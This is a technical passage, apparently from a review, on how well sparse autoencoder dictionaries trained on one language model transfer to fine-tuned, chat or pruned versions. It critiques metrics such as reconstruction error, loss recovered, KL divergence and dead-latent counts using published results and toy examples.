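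The paper concludes that middle layers are the most sensitive to pruning, based on an average over eight metrics and all three pruning methods. For variance explained, this holds under Wanda and SparseGPT, but under magnitude pruning the late layers lose more (0.114 compared with 0.098) and their MSE doubles. The middle layers have the lowest perturbation energy (ε²) of the three groups. Gupte and colleagues suggest that their sensitivity comes from changes accumulated in earlier layers, which ε² leaves out because it treats the layer's input as unchanged. Pruning early layers less and later layers more lowered the Wanda model's perplexity from 212 to 148, but the paper gives no dictionary scores for the resulting model.

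The proof also assumes that L is finite, which is true of ReLU dictionaries but not of the Gemma dictionaries, which use JumpReLU. With a threshold of 0.5, raising a latent's input from 0.50 to 0.51 raises its output from 0 to 0.51, a change 51 times as large. This ratio grows without bound as the step across the threshold shrinks, so no finite L exists. TopK has the same problem when two latents change places in the ranking.

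For someone who wants to keep the labels, δ is more informative than the error. The input to a latent's firing rule changes by at most ‖δ‖ times the length of the latent's encoder row. If this bound is less than the input's original distance from the threshold, the change can't affect whether a JumpReLU latent fires. A low error gives no such guarantee. In the toy swap, the error stays at zero even though the French and legal activations each move by a squared distance of 2. Measuring δ requires running the same tokens through both models.

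### A native dictionary with lower error and less useful latents

A lower error for a native dictionary than for a frozen one does not by itself show that the frozen dictionary has deteriorated, because the comparison also needs the number of latents that fire. In a 2025 study of compressed models that shows why, Gupte and colleagues pruned half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with Wanda and tested the dictionaries on the residual stream after layer 12.

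| | Frozen | Frozen, with 25% of its weights removed | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 1.68 | 1.70 | 1.49 |
| Variance explained | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Cosine | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.938 |
| Latents firing per token | 82 | 89 | 4,659 |
| SCR, ten latents deleted | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.047 |

The native dictionary scored better than the frozen dictionary on all three measures of reconstruction, but it used more than 50 times as many latents on each token. An activation in this model has only 2,304 entries, so the native dictionary had about two active latents per entry. Good reconstruction is easy under those conditions and provides little evidence that individual latents mean anything. The native dictionary's low SCR score fits this explanation, but it scored higher than the frozen dictionary (0.64 to 0.58) on the RAVEL test of changing a city's country without changing its other attributes.

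In the same study, Gupte and colleagues zeroed up to 90% of the dictionary's own weights on a pruned GPT-2 Small, and reconstruction error on the residual stream rose only slightly. They did not test whether the dictionary's latents still fired on the same text afterwards.

Some of the study's comparisons are unreliable. At the output of the MLP, a sublayer within each layer, the model's loss without any dictionary is 5.06 in the frozen dictionary's results and 3.13 in the others. This loss should be identical if the model and text are the same, so something other than the dictionary must have differed.

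### Five generations of training on a model's own output

A model that developers keep training may drift a little further from its dictionary with each update. In the self-consuming training study, Gupte and colleagues trained each generation on about 5.1 million tokens generated by the previous one. They define damage as the gap at the same generation between this series and the control series trained on human text, so the effects of ordinary further training largely cancel out.

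The models themselves got worse at predicting human text. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times that of the control, and Gemma's was 1.46 times.

For Pythia, the team tested dictionaries of three sizes and three designs at layer 8 of 12. The frozen dictionary's reconstruction gap grew in every case and was worst for the largest dictionary. The gap in the number of active latents also widened, and some of it remained after adaptation, mainly for the JumpReLU dictionary.

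Adaptation did not restore the performance of probes limited to a few latents, and the single-latent probe lost the most. Probes on all the latents lost little or nothing. SCR also showed damage at most settings, which adaptation didn't consistently remove. TPP stayed near zero or changed sign.

In Gemma, the damage depended on depth. Reconstruction with the frozen dictionaries barely changed at layer 5, worsened moderately at layer 12 and worsened a lot at layer 19. Adaptation nearly closed the gap at all three layers. The tests of individual latents gave mixed results:

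- Sparse probing showed sustained damage only at layer 12, and adaptation repaired much of it.
- SCR damage appeared in later generations, and adaptation reduced it without consistently removing it.
- TPP showed no pattern.

The difference between the two models may partly reflect how they were trained. Gemma's weights were stored at a precision that can round very small updates to zero, so Gupte and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between the models. The error bars cover repeated adaptations of the dictionary but not repeated training of the model, so the Pythia result could be partly due to chance in a single training run.

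*DLM-Scope* (2026) also found that depth matters in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base version were nearly as good on the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested.

### Why the same reconstruction allows different latents

Gupte and colleagues analyse a simplified linear dictionary without a firing rule to explain the Pythia result. Its decoder W has k orthonormal columns, and its encoder is the transpose Wᵀ. For an activation x, the latent values are z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is x̂ = Wz = WWᵀx.

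Now let Q be any rotation of the k latents, so that QQᵀ = I, and replace W with W′ = WQ. The new reconstruction is

W′W′ᵀx = WQQᵀWᵀx = WWᵀx

which is the same as before for every input. The latent values, however, change to z′ = Qᵀz. Reconstruction error determines which space the columns of W span, but not which directions within that space the individual latents represent.

For example, let z₁ be 1 when a text is French and z₂ be 1 when it is legal. Rotating the two latents by 45 degrees gives these values:

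| Text | Old latents | New latents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French only | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Legal only | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| French and legal | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The first new latent has the same value for French-only and legal-only text. The second has the same value for text that is both French and legal as for text that is neither. Neither latent alone can identify French in all four cases, but the two together can, because (z′₁ − z′₂)/√2 equals the old z₁. More generally, any linear probe a on the old latents has an exact counterpart Qᵀa on the new ones, so a probe on all the latents works as well as before, though a probe on a single latent may fail. The pattern in Pythia is consistent with such a rotation but doesn't prove that adaptation rotated the latents.

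Real dictionaries are more constrained than the linear one. Most don't allow negative values, and a rotation usually makes more latents fire on each token, which their training discourages. These constraints still allow some choices of Q, such as one that exchanges two latents, which changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of latents that fire. The toy swap has the same effect, except that it exchanges the model's activations instead of the latents.

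Sparse dictionaries trained on real models can also reach similar reconstruction error with different latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose without them. Only 6.4% of the top 50 had a close match in another run, because each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of latents. A small penalty on the size of latent values raised this to 94.9%. Reconstruction error outside the dominant direction hardly changed, from 0.1394 to 0.1387, and the number of active latents stayed at about 64. A test of only error and sparsity would have missed an almost complete change in the most important latents.

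Training for lower error can also make latents more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built classifiers from latents to recognise AI-written text. They adapted Google's dictionaries to the kind of text they were classifying, left Gemma-2-2B unchanged, and kept only latents whose labels predicted their firing well. With the adapted dictionaries, the classifier's F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, rose from 81 to 92 on one test set of unfamiliar text. When they also fine-tuned the model, the score was only 75, but a detector using the fine-tuned model directly scored 75 too, so the loss probably came from the model and not from adapting the dictionary. The labels were generated during the study, so the results do not show whether labels from before the adaptation would have stayed accurate.

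### High error with labels that may still be true

LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a small, low-rank change to its weights. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained four adapters for Gemma-2-9B on instructions and fed their effects through Google's dictionaries. At all six layers tested, the reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the input. This appears to be a severe case of a new model adding directions that the old dictionary lacks. Prasanth K concludes that safety audits using the base model's dictionaries may miss what an adapter adds.

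However, for each token, the study gave the dictionary only the adapted model's activation minus the base model's, rather than the adapted model's whole activation. The dictionary's thresholds and constant vector were fitted to whole activations, so it can fail to rebuild the difference even if it rebuilds the new activation perfectly. In the toy dictionary, suppose an adapter changes a French token from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1.3, 0, 0, 0). The dictionary rebuilds the new activation exactly. But the difference, (0.3, 0, 0, 0), is below the threshold of 0.5, so no latent fires and the relative error is 1. A nonzero constant vector can push the error above 1, because the dictionary adds it whatever the input. This might help explain why the error was worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest.

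Other results in the study suggest that adaptation had changed the model little. The adapted and base activations scored above 0.93 on CKA, a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, and the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts.

Prasanth K also trained dictionaries on the differences and compared their latents' directions with those in Google's dictionaries. Each latent's best match had a cosine of 0.071 on average, which is roughly chance, because the best of 16,384 random directions would reach about 0.07 in a space of this size. The paper treats 0.071 as slightly above a chance level of zero, but zero is the average for one random pair. The result could mean that the adapters use new directions or that many latents in the new dictionaries had learned little. Comparing two dictionaries trained separately on the base model would help to distinguish these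 explanations, but the study doesn't do this.

The dictionaries trained on the differences reduced the error by 46% to 86%, so the differences have some structure that a specialised dictionary can learn. The study did not measure the base dictionary's error on the adapted model's full activations or test any of the old labels. It therefore gives no direct evidence that the frozen dictionary or its labels fail on the adapted model.

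### What a high or low error justifies

If reconstruction error on the new model is low and about as many latents fire as on the source model, it is reasonable to treat the new activations as within the dictionary's range, but not to assume that the latents' original labels still describe what they represent.

A low error also doesn't show that the model still works well, even with a native dictionary. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, the FVU of native dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B fell from 0.367 to 0.241 when Wanda removed 60% of the weights, while the model's perplexity rose above 110,000. The paper suggests that pruning made the activations simpler, which would make them easier to reconstruct.

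High reconstruction error is a reason for caution about what the dictionary leaves out, though it doesn't show that the labels are wrong. If a latent labelled "requests for dangerous instructions" is inactive while the reconstruction misses much of the activation, the model may be representing the danger in the missing part.

Adapting the dictionary helps to identify the cause of a high error. In their linear analysis, Gupte and colleagues split the frozen dictionary's error into two parts:

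error of frozen dictionary = error of best adapted dictionary + staleness penalty

The staleness penalty is the extra reconstruction error from keeping the old directions. It is zero if the only change is that the activations vary more, by the same amount in every direction, and it grows as the directions that matter most for reconstruction turn away from the old ones. If adaptation removes most of the error, the old directions no longer fit the new model well. If the error stays high after thorough adaptation, the new activations are harder for a dictionary of that size and sparsity to reconstruct, and replacing the old directions will not help much.

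## Cross-entropy loss recovered

Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. Reconstruction error instead weighs every part of an activation by its size, even though the model's later layers may ignore a large part and depend on a small one.

### Three runs of the new model

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss on a text is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A token with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with p = 1 has a loss of 0.

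*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the test as three runs over the same text:

1. Run the new model unchanged and record its loss, L_clean.
2. Run it again, replace the activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, let the later layers continue from there, and record L_dict.
3. Run it a third time with that activation set to zero (zero ablation) and record L_zero.

The score compares the three losses:

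loss recovered = (L_zero − L_dict) / (L_zero − L_clean)

It is 100% if the reconstructions leave the loss unchanged, 0% if they are no better than zeros, and negative if they are worse.

The first run gives the new model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power L_clean. That run doesn't use the dictionary, so perplexity doesn't measure whether the dictionary fits the model. The pruned Gemma 3 1B with a perplexity of about 34,000 has a clean loss of 10.4 nats, and a dictionary that added nothing to this loss would still score 100%. Perplexity can also improve while latents degrade, as Duan found with quantization.

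### Base dictionaries on three chat models

Kissane and colleagues (2024) produced the first main result on moving dictionaries from base models to chat models. For each of three model pairs, they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, both on the residual stream at a middle layer. They trained the dictionaries on text from the Pile, a large public text collection, and tested them on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the same collection. The table gives the results on the chat models.

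| Chat model | Dictionary | L_clean | L_dict | L_zero | Loss recovered | Variance explained | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | frozen | 1.70 | 1.80 | 10.37 | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B | native | 1.70 | 1.78 | 10.37 | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | frozen | 2.99 | 3.23 | 12.99 | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | native | 2.99 | 3.42 | 12.99 | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
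| Gemma v1 2B | frozen | 3.13 | 10.12 | 12.45 | 25.32% | −1,499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B | native | 3.13 | 3.19 | 12.45 | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |

For the frozen dictionary on Mistral, the calculation is

(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 = 98.85%

The native dictionary scores only 0.16 percentage points higher on loss recovered, but the two differ more on the other measures. The frozen dictionary leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the native one, even though it uses a quarter more latents per token.

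The difference looks small because the denominator is 8.67 nats. The zero-ablated loss is 10.37, which equals ln 32,000, the loss of a model that gives each of Mistral's 32,000 tokens the same probability. The scale therefore runs from uniform guessing to the full model, and almost any reconstruction that keeps some information about the text will score near the top. Even a score of 90% would mean a loss of 2.57, which raises the perplexity from 5.5 to 13.

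On Qwen, the frozen dictionary preserves the model's predictions better than the native one and uses fewer latents, but it explains 17 percentage points less of the variance. Some of the variance it misses apparently matters little for predicting text from the Pile.

On Gemma v1 2B, transfer from the base model to the chat model clearly failed by every measure. Transfer from chat to base was even worse. The chat model's dictionary raised the base model's loss from 2.11 to 98.30, and an average of 6,928 latents fired on each token. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat versions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* later found that a Gemma-2b dictionary also degraded on a fine-tuned version. Loss recovered is good at detecting failures of this size, but variance explained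 is too.

### The tokens left out of the average

These results exclude activations of unusual length, which dictionaries trained on the other model of the pair reconstructed very badly. Such activations made up less than 0.25% of the tokens in every model. Most came from the marker that begins each text, and in Mistral many came from line breaks. If they are left in, their reconstruction errors can also affect later tokens that attend to these positions.

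With these activations included, the frozen dictionary's mean squared error on the Mistral chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350. Its variance explained fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, but loss recovered fell only from 98.85% to 98.38%. On the Qwen chat model, variance explained fell to −160%, but loss recovered was still 93%.

Adapting the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens largely corrected the error on Mistral. The adapted dictionary recovered 98.75% of the loss with the unusual activations included and explained 65.4% of the variance. It used 86 latents per token, fewer than the native dictionary.

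Kissane and colleagues suggest that people can probably use base dictionaries to interpret and steer chat models. Their measurements support the reconstruction claim at middle layers, but interpretation depends on the label claim and steering depends on the effect claim. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the adapted dictionary is as interpretable as one trained from scratch, and that the adapted dictionary would be less useful if its latents were harder to interpret.

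### Raw loss increase

Reporting L_dict − L_clean, often called delta loss, avoids the large denominator. It is the main fidelity measure in *Gemma Scope*. On the Mistral chat model, delta loss is 0.10 for the frozen dictionary and 0.08 for the native one, a difference that is easier to see than 98.85% against 99.01% loss recovered.

Delta loss is hard to compare between sites in a model. *Gemma Scope* found it consistently higher for dictionaries on the residual stream than for those on the output of a single sublayer, although their FVU was similar. This is likely because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers pass on, while one sublayer adds only a small part of it.

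Comparisons between models can also mislead. *Llama Scope* (2024) tested dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The layer 15 dictionary added 0.162 nats to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the chat model's loss on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The paper warns that the smaller increase doesn't mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, because predictions on the new task may be less sensitive to errors. It found no significant degradation at other layers except the last, where the dictionary reads activations just before the model's final normalisation.

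Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, needed dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, but Google had released them only for the base version. They tested whether the base dictionaries transferred by measuring delta loss on 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Delta loss was 0.8631 on the base model and 0.8860 on the chat model, and they concluded that the dictionary can transfer.

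The two increases are close, but both are large. Adding 0.86 nats multiplies perplexity by about 2.4, so the reconstruction loses much of what either model uses to predict text. The same increase would still give a loss recovered of 92% if setting the activation to zero raised the loss from 2.11 to 12.45, as it does in the base Gemma v1 2B. Farrell and colleagues had no dictionary trained for the chat model to compare against, so their result shows that the transferred dictionary is about equally inaccurate on both models, but not that it is as good as a native one.

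### Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over some text instead of with zero. This usually damages the model less, especially on the residual stream, and so gives a smaller denominator. If mean ablation gave Mistral a loss of 7 nats, the frozen dictionary would recover 98.1% and the native one 98.5%. The scores would be slightly further apart than with zero ablation, but still close to 100%.

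A small denominator causes a different problem. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), loss recovered exceeded 100% at one attention site in a Gemma model. Replacing the activation there with its mean lowered the loss, so the site was slightly worsening the model's predictions on the test text. The paper traced this to a difference between the text used for the dictionaries and the text used to train Gemma.

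Arthur Conmy, a co-author of that paper, said in an online discussion that the team kept zero ablation mostly for continuity with earlier work by Anthropic. Zero ablation is also easier to explain, because mean ablation requires choosing which text to average over. After a transfer, a tester must also choose whether to take the average from the source model or the new one.

### KL divergence

Cross-entropy loss considers only the probability of the token that came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole set of predictions:

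KL = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability that the unchanged model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability it gives with the reconstruction in place, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the unchanged model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss is 0.69 in both cases. The KL divergence is 0.42 because the reconstruction swapped the probabilities of the other two tokens.

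KL divergence is zero only when all the probabilities match, and it can't become negative. Cross-entropy loss can fall when the reconstruction happens to improve a prediction, even though the dictionary has changed the model's behaviour. *DLM-Scope* found that inserting dictionaries with few active latents into the early layers of Dream-7B lowered the loss.

Gupte and colleagues report a normalised KL score alongside the loss score for their compressed models. The KL score uses the divergence after ablation as its baseline, so a very destructive ablation can inflate it, just as it can inflate the loss score.

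### Pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues object that zero ablation damages the model so badly that even a poor dictionary can score well. They propose converting L_dict into the amount of training compute that would produce a model with the same loss. The tester reads this amount off a curve of loss against training compute for models of the same kind.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports a loss recovered of 98.2% for a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. But when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

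The two figures are compatible because a large reduction in training compute raises the loss only slightly. Suppose a model has a clean loss of 2.0 and a zero-ablated loss of 12, and that a tenfold reduction in compute would raise the clean loss by 12%, to 2.24. A dictionary whose reconstructions produced a loss of 2.24 would recover 97.6%, even though that loss matches a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

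The curve requires a series of smaller models, and Conmy considers the measure useful but too resource-intensive to replace loss recovered. The curve also describes models that have had only ordinary pretraining, so a chat-tuned or pruned model may not lie on it even without a dictionary.

### Why a perfect score does not support the labels

In the toy swap of French and legal text, the reconstructions are exact, so the later layers receive the same input as in the clean run and make the same predictions. L_dict therefore equals L_clean, and the score is 100% even though two of the three labels are false.

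For the other toy breakages, we assume that the later layers predict which of the three kinds of text will continue. They assign all the probability to the kind with the strongest signal, or divide it equally between kinds whose signals tie for strongest. The clean loss is then 0, and the zero-ablated loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

| Change in the new model | FVU | Loss recovered | Labels now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
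| Swap | 0 | 100% | French, legal |
| Broadening | 0 | 100% | legal |
| Rotation | 0.25 | 79% | legal |
| New direction | 0.38 | 100% | none |
| All activations halved | 1.5 | 0% | none, but no latent fires |

After the rotation, the reconstruction of a legal token gives equal signals for French and legal text. The model assigns each a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 nats on a third of the tokens. With the new direction, the reconstruction drops the sign of a security hole, but the model can still tell that the text is Python. The missing information shows up in reconstruction error but not in loss recovered.

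Like reconstruction error, loss recovered does not measure which latents fired. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats it as a proxy for completeness, how much of the activation's information the dictionary preserves. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient.

Even when faulty latents affect the predictions, they can barely change the average loss. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and its failure adds 1 nat to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0001 nats. If 500 such latents fail on different tokens, the average rises by 0.05 nats, which would lower the score on Mistral by only about 0.6 percentage points. A latent for dangerous instructions would rarely fire on ordinary web text, so its failure would have almost no effect on the score.

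A few latents can affect the loss much more than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that removing the 50 latents with the largest individual effects from a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss by 5.65 nats per prediction. A dictionary can therefore score highly if these few latents transfer well, even if most of the others do not.

Training can also reduce the added loss without reliably improving the latents. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained dictionaries as usual but added KL divergence to the objective for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the added loss by 20% to 50%, but some scores on SAEBench's tests of concepts rose and others fell. Small changes to the language model's weights gave similar reductions, and combining the methods helped little more, which suggests that they all correct the same simple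 error. The difference in loss between the frozen and native dictionaries for Mistral is about as large as the change this short training can produce, so it is weak evidence of the quality of their latents.

The score may be too close to its maximum to distinguish between dictionaries. *C²R* (2026) compares several dictionary designs, and all but one kept the loss at or below the original model's across the sparsity levels tested.

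### Which text to use for a chat model

Testing on chat models matters because most public dictionaries come from base models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, covers seven Qwen models, only one of which is a chat model. The meaning of the loss depends on whether a tester measures it on ordinary prose, users' prompts or the chat model's own replies.

Kissane and colleagues tried all three on the Mistral chat model. For the conversations, they took about 50 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, let the model reply, and inserted the reconstructions only in the part being tested.

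| Text | L_clean | L_dict, frozen | L_dict, native | Loss recovered, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 98.85% |
| User prompts | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.17 | 99.95% |
| Model's own replies | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 97.42% |

The score on user prompts is the highest and the hardest to interpret. Chat training teaches a model to write good replies, not to predict what users will type, so a change to its activations can improve these predictions by accident. On the Qwen chat model's user prompts, the frozen dictionary lowered the loss from 4.20 to 3.69 and scored 104%, while the native dictionary raised it to 6.55 and scored 78%. *Gemma Scope* also reports that base dictionaries sometimes lowered the loss on user prompts.

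The model's own replies are closer to what people want to inspect. The clean loss on these replies is very low in the table because the model always chose its most probable token. The frozen dictionary tripled this loss but still scored 97% on loss recovered.

If the tester instead draws each reply token at random according to the model's probabilities, the loss has a useful property. The expected increase is

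Σ p(t) · [−ln q(t)] − Σ p(t) · [−ln p(t)] = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

which is the KL divergence. On such text the expected loss can't fall, and delta loss estimates how much the dictionary has changed the model's predictions as a whole.

*Gemma Scope* sampled 1,024 replies this way from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base dictionaries added almost as little loss as native ones, but the gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes the weight given to old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a base dictionary could miss chat-specific features and still do well on loss. The comparison may also be too favourable to the base dictionaries, because the team trained the native ones on web documents wrapped in chat markers, not on real conversations.

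## Counts of active, dead and dense latents

Counting how often latents fire is the easiest way to examine the latents themselves rather than just the dictionary's output, because it doesn't require labels or running the model's later layers again. Many papers use these counts as a basic check. For example, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) includes L0 and the share of dead latents among the "health metrics" it reports to show that its dictionaries for image models work well enough for its experiments.

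### Firing rates

The firing rate of latent j is the share of the N test tokens on which its value is above zero:

fⱼ = (number of tokens on which latent j fires) / N

The usual counts follow from these rates:

- L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token, is the sum of all the rates.
- A dead latent has a rate of zero on the test text.
- A dense latent has a high rate. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use the common cutoff of 10% of tokens.
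- A density histogram shows how many latents have each rate. Testers plot log₁₀ fⱼ because the rates span several orders of magnitude, and add a tiny constant first so that dead latents have a finite value.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that L0 depends only on the mean of the histogram, not on its spread. A dictionary of 10,000 latents that each fire on 0.5% of tokens has an L0 of 50. L0 is also 50 if 100 of the latents fire on half of all tokens and the other 9,900 are dead.

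Dictionaries with similar L0 can differ widely in how many latents fire on more than 0.1% of tokens. Anthropic compared a standard dictionary with a gated one, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The standard dictionary had an L0 of 38 and 360 latents above that threshold, while the gated one had an L0 of 37 and 4,998 latents above it.

### How much text it takes to call a latent dead

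A latent that fires once per million tokens will probably look dead in a sample of 256,000. If firings were independent, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN) = e^(−0.256) ≈ 77%

If a latent fires on a fraction f of tokens, a sample needs about 3/f tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one firing. For a latent that fires on one token in a million, that is 3 million tokens. Firings usually cluster in the few documents on the relevant subject, so the number needed in practice is higher.

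Papers differ widely in how much data they use to decide that a latent is dead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* calls a latent dead if it never fires in 256,000 tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) requires 5 million inputs without a firing, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) requires 10 million. Percentages of dead latents from different papers are therefore not comparable. Within one transfer, dead latents should be counted on the same text and the same number of tokens for the source model and the new model.

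Counting only latents above a minimum firing rate is less sensitive to sample size. Duan counts a latent as active if it fires on more than 0.1% of tokens. On Pythia-70M, this gave 5,609 active latents with 50,000 tokens and 5,688 with 200,000. But this cutoff excludes rare latents. In Gemma-2-2B, only 7,144 of 16,384 latents passed it. A latent that fires on requests for dangerous instructions would probably fall below the cutoff on ordinary web text, and would then be missing from every statistic computed on the active latents.

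### L0 depends on the firing rule

L0 can't show whether a TopK dictionary has transferred, because it equals k even on activations from an unrelated model, unless fewer than k latents have positive values. Individual latents' firing rates can still change, but one can rise only if others fall. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 Small had many dense latents when k was 512, and that these latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

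Competition between latents also affects the dead count. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes latents whose input to the firing rule is never positive from latents whose input is sometimes positive but never reaches the top k. On a new model, a TopK latent could therefore die because other latents have grown stronger, even though the model still uses that latent's direction on the same text.

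Some dictionaries select active latents by a different rule after training. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents per token can vary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains that researchers then convert such a dictionary to JumpReLU, with one fixed threshold for all latents. Its L0 can therefore change on a new model, even though the name BatchTopK suggests a fixed count.

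L0 can be too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained a dictionary with L0 set to 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary that had the true features but could use only 5 at a time. The trained dictionary got the lower error by mixing correlated features within single latents. If a fine-tuned model uses more features per token than its source, keeping the old k when adapting a TopK dictionary could cause the same mixing. Raising k partway through training may not fully fix this. In the artificial data, dictionaries that started with L0 too low still had many wrong latents after training at the correct value.

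Resetting dead latents during training can also hide a problem that the dead count might have shown. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* trained native TopK dictionaries and reset their dead latents every 2,000 steps. For Gemma 3 1B, all 9,216 latents were alive in every condition, including one where pruning had raised the model's perplexity above a million.

### Two fine-tuned models, several metrics

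*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports an early side-by-side test of these metrics. It applied a ready-made dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 6 of Gemma-2b to a version of that model fine-tuned on Python, and one of 65,536 latents for layer 8 of Mistral-7B to MetaMath, a version fine-tuned on mathematics. It kept both dictionaries frozen and ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text.

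| Model | L0 | Loss increase | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, source | 53.6 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2b, Python | 84.7 | 4.21 | −10.27 | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B, source | 83.4 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.76% |
| Mistral-7B, MetaMath | 90.2 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64% |

On the Python model, the dictionary's squared error was more than 11 times that of always predicting the mean activation, yet the share of dead latents fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. Researchers try to reduce the number of dead latents during training because they waste capacity. Here, however, the fall meant that nearly 8,000 latents had begun to fire on activations unlike any they were trained on. Latents that never fired on the source model can't have reliable labels, because there are no examples to base them on.

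On Mistral, the number of dead latents also fell slightly, by a net of about 80. Some dead latents revived, and a smaller number of live ones died.

The team concluded that revived latents fire only weakly and that a little further training of the dictionary could correct them. For Gemma, the highest value among 100 revived latents was 1.1, which supports the claim that they fire weakly. For their other evidence, an "activation error", they added 10⁻¹⁰ to each value, took the base-10 logarithm, and averaged the absolute difference between the two models. A silent latent has a logarithm of −10 and a latent with a value of 1 has a logarithm of 0, so each token on which the latent fires in only one model adds about 10 to the sum. Even a value of 0.01 adds 8. The error is therefore roughly ten times the firing rate and barely measures how strongly the latents fire.

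Gemma's revived latents had a mean error of 0.025, so each fired on about 0.25% of tokens on average. If the 100 sampled latents were typical, the revived latents together added about 20 to L0, most of its rise of 31. Two of Gemma's latents died in the Python model. Their errors were 0.34 and 3.19, so they had fired on roughly 3% and 30% of tokens in the source model. The dictionary therefore lost one of its most active latents even though its number of dead latents fell by thousands.

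Some of the new firing may come from very few tokens. The team removed unusually long activation vectors before measuring loss and variance, but left them in the counts. These vectors made up 0.24% of Gemma's tokens, close to the revived latents' average firing rate, so thousands of latents may have fired on the same tokens. However, latent values of at most 1.1 seem low for such long vectors, and the team did not check whether the tokens overlapped. Counting latents with and without these tokens would show how much of the new firing comes from them.

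Individual latents behaved much more consistently across the Mistral models than across the Gemma models. Log firing rates across all latents correlated at 0.94 between the Mistral models and 0.47 between the Gemma models. The Gemma figure depends partly on the constant added to zero rates, because almost half of the latents were dead in the source model. For a sample of 1,000 latents that were neither dead nor dense, the team also correlated each latent's values over the same tokens to test whether it fires in the same places. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma latents scored above 0.8, so a few may have kept their meaning even though reconstruction had failed, but the team did not read the text on which these latents fired.

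A further score wrongly suggested that Gemma's latents had kept their effects. A latent's direct effect on the predicted tokens is U d, where d is its decoder direction and U is the model's final matrix, which converts activations into scores for each token. The team correlated U d in the source model with U′ d in the fine-tuned one and got an average correlation of 0.952. They later added a note calling this result misleading. The dictionary was frozen, so d was identical for both models, and the score showed only that fine-tuning had changed the final matrix very little. It did not test whether the fine-tuned model still used direction d for the same feature.

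### How a shift in the average activation revives latents

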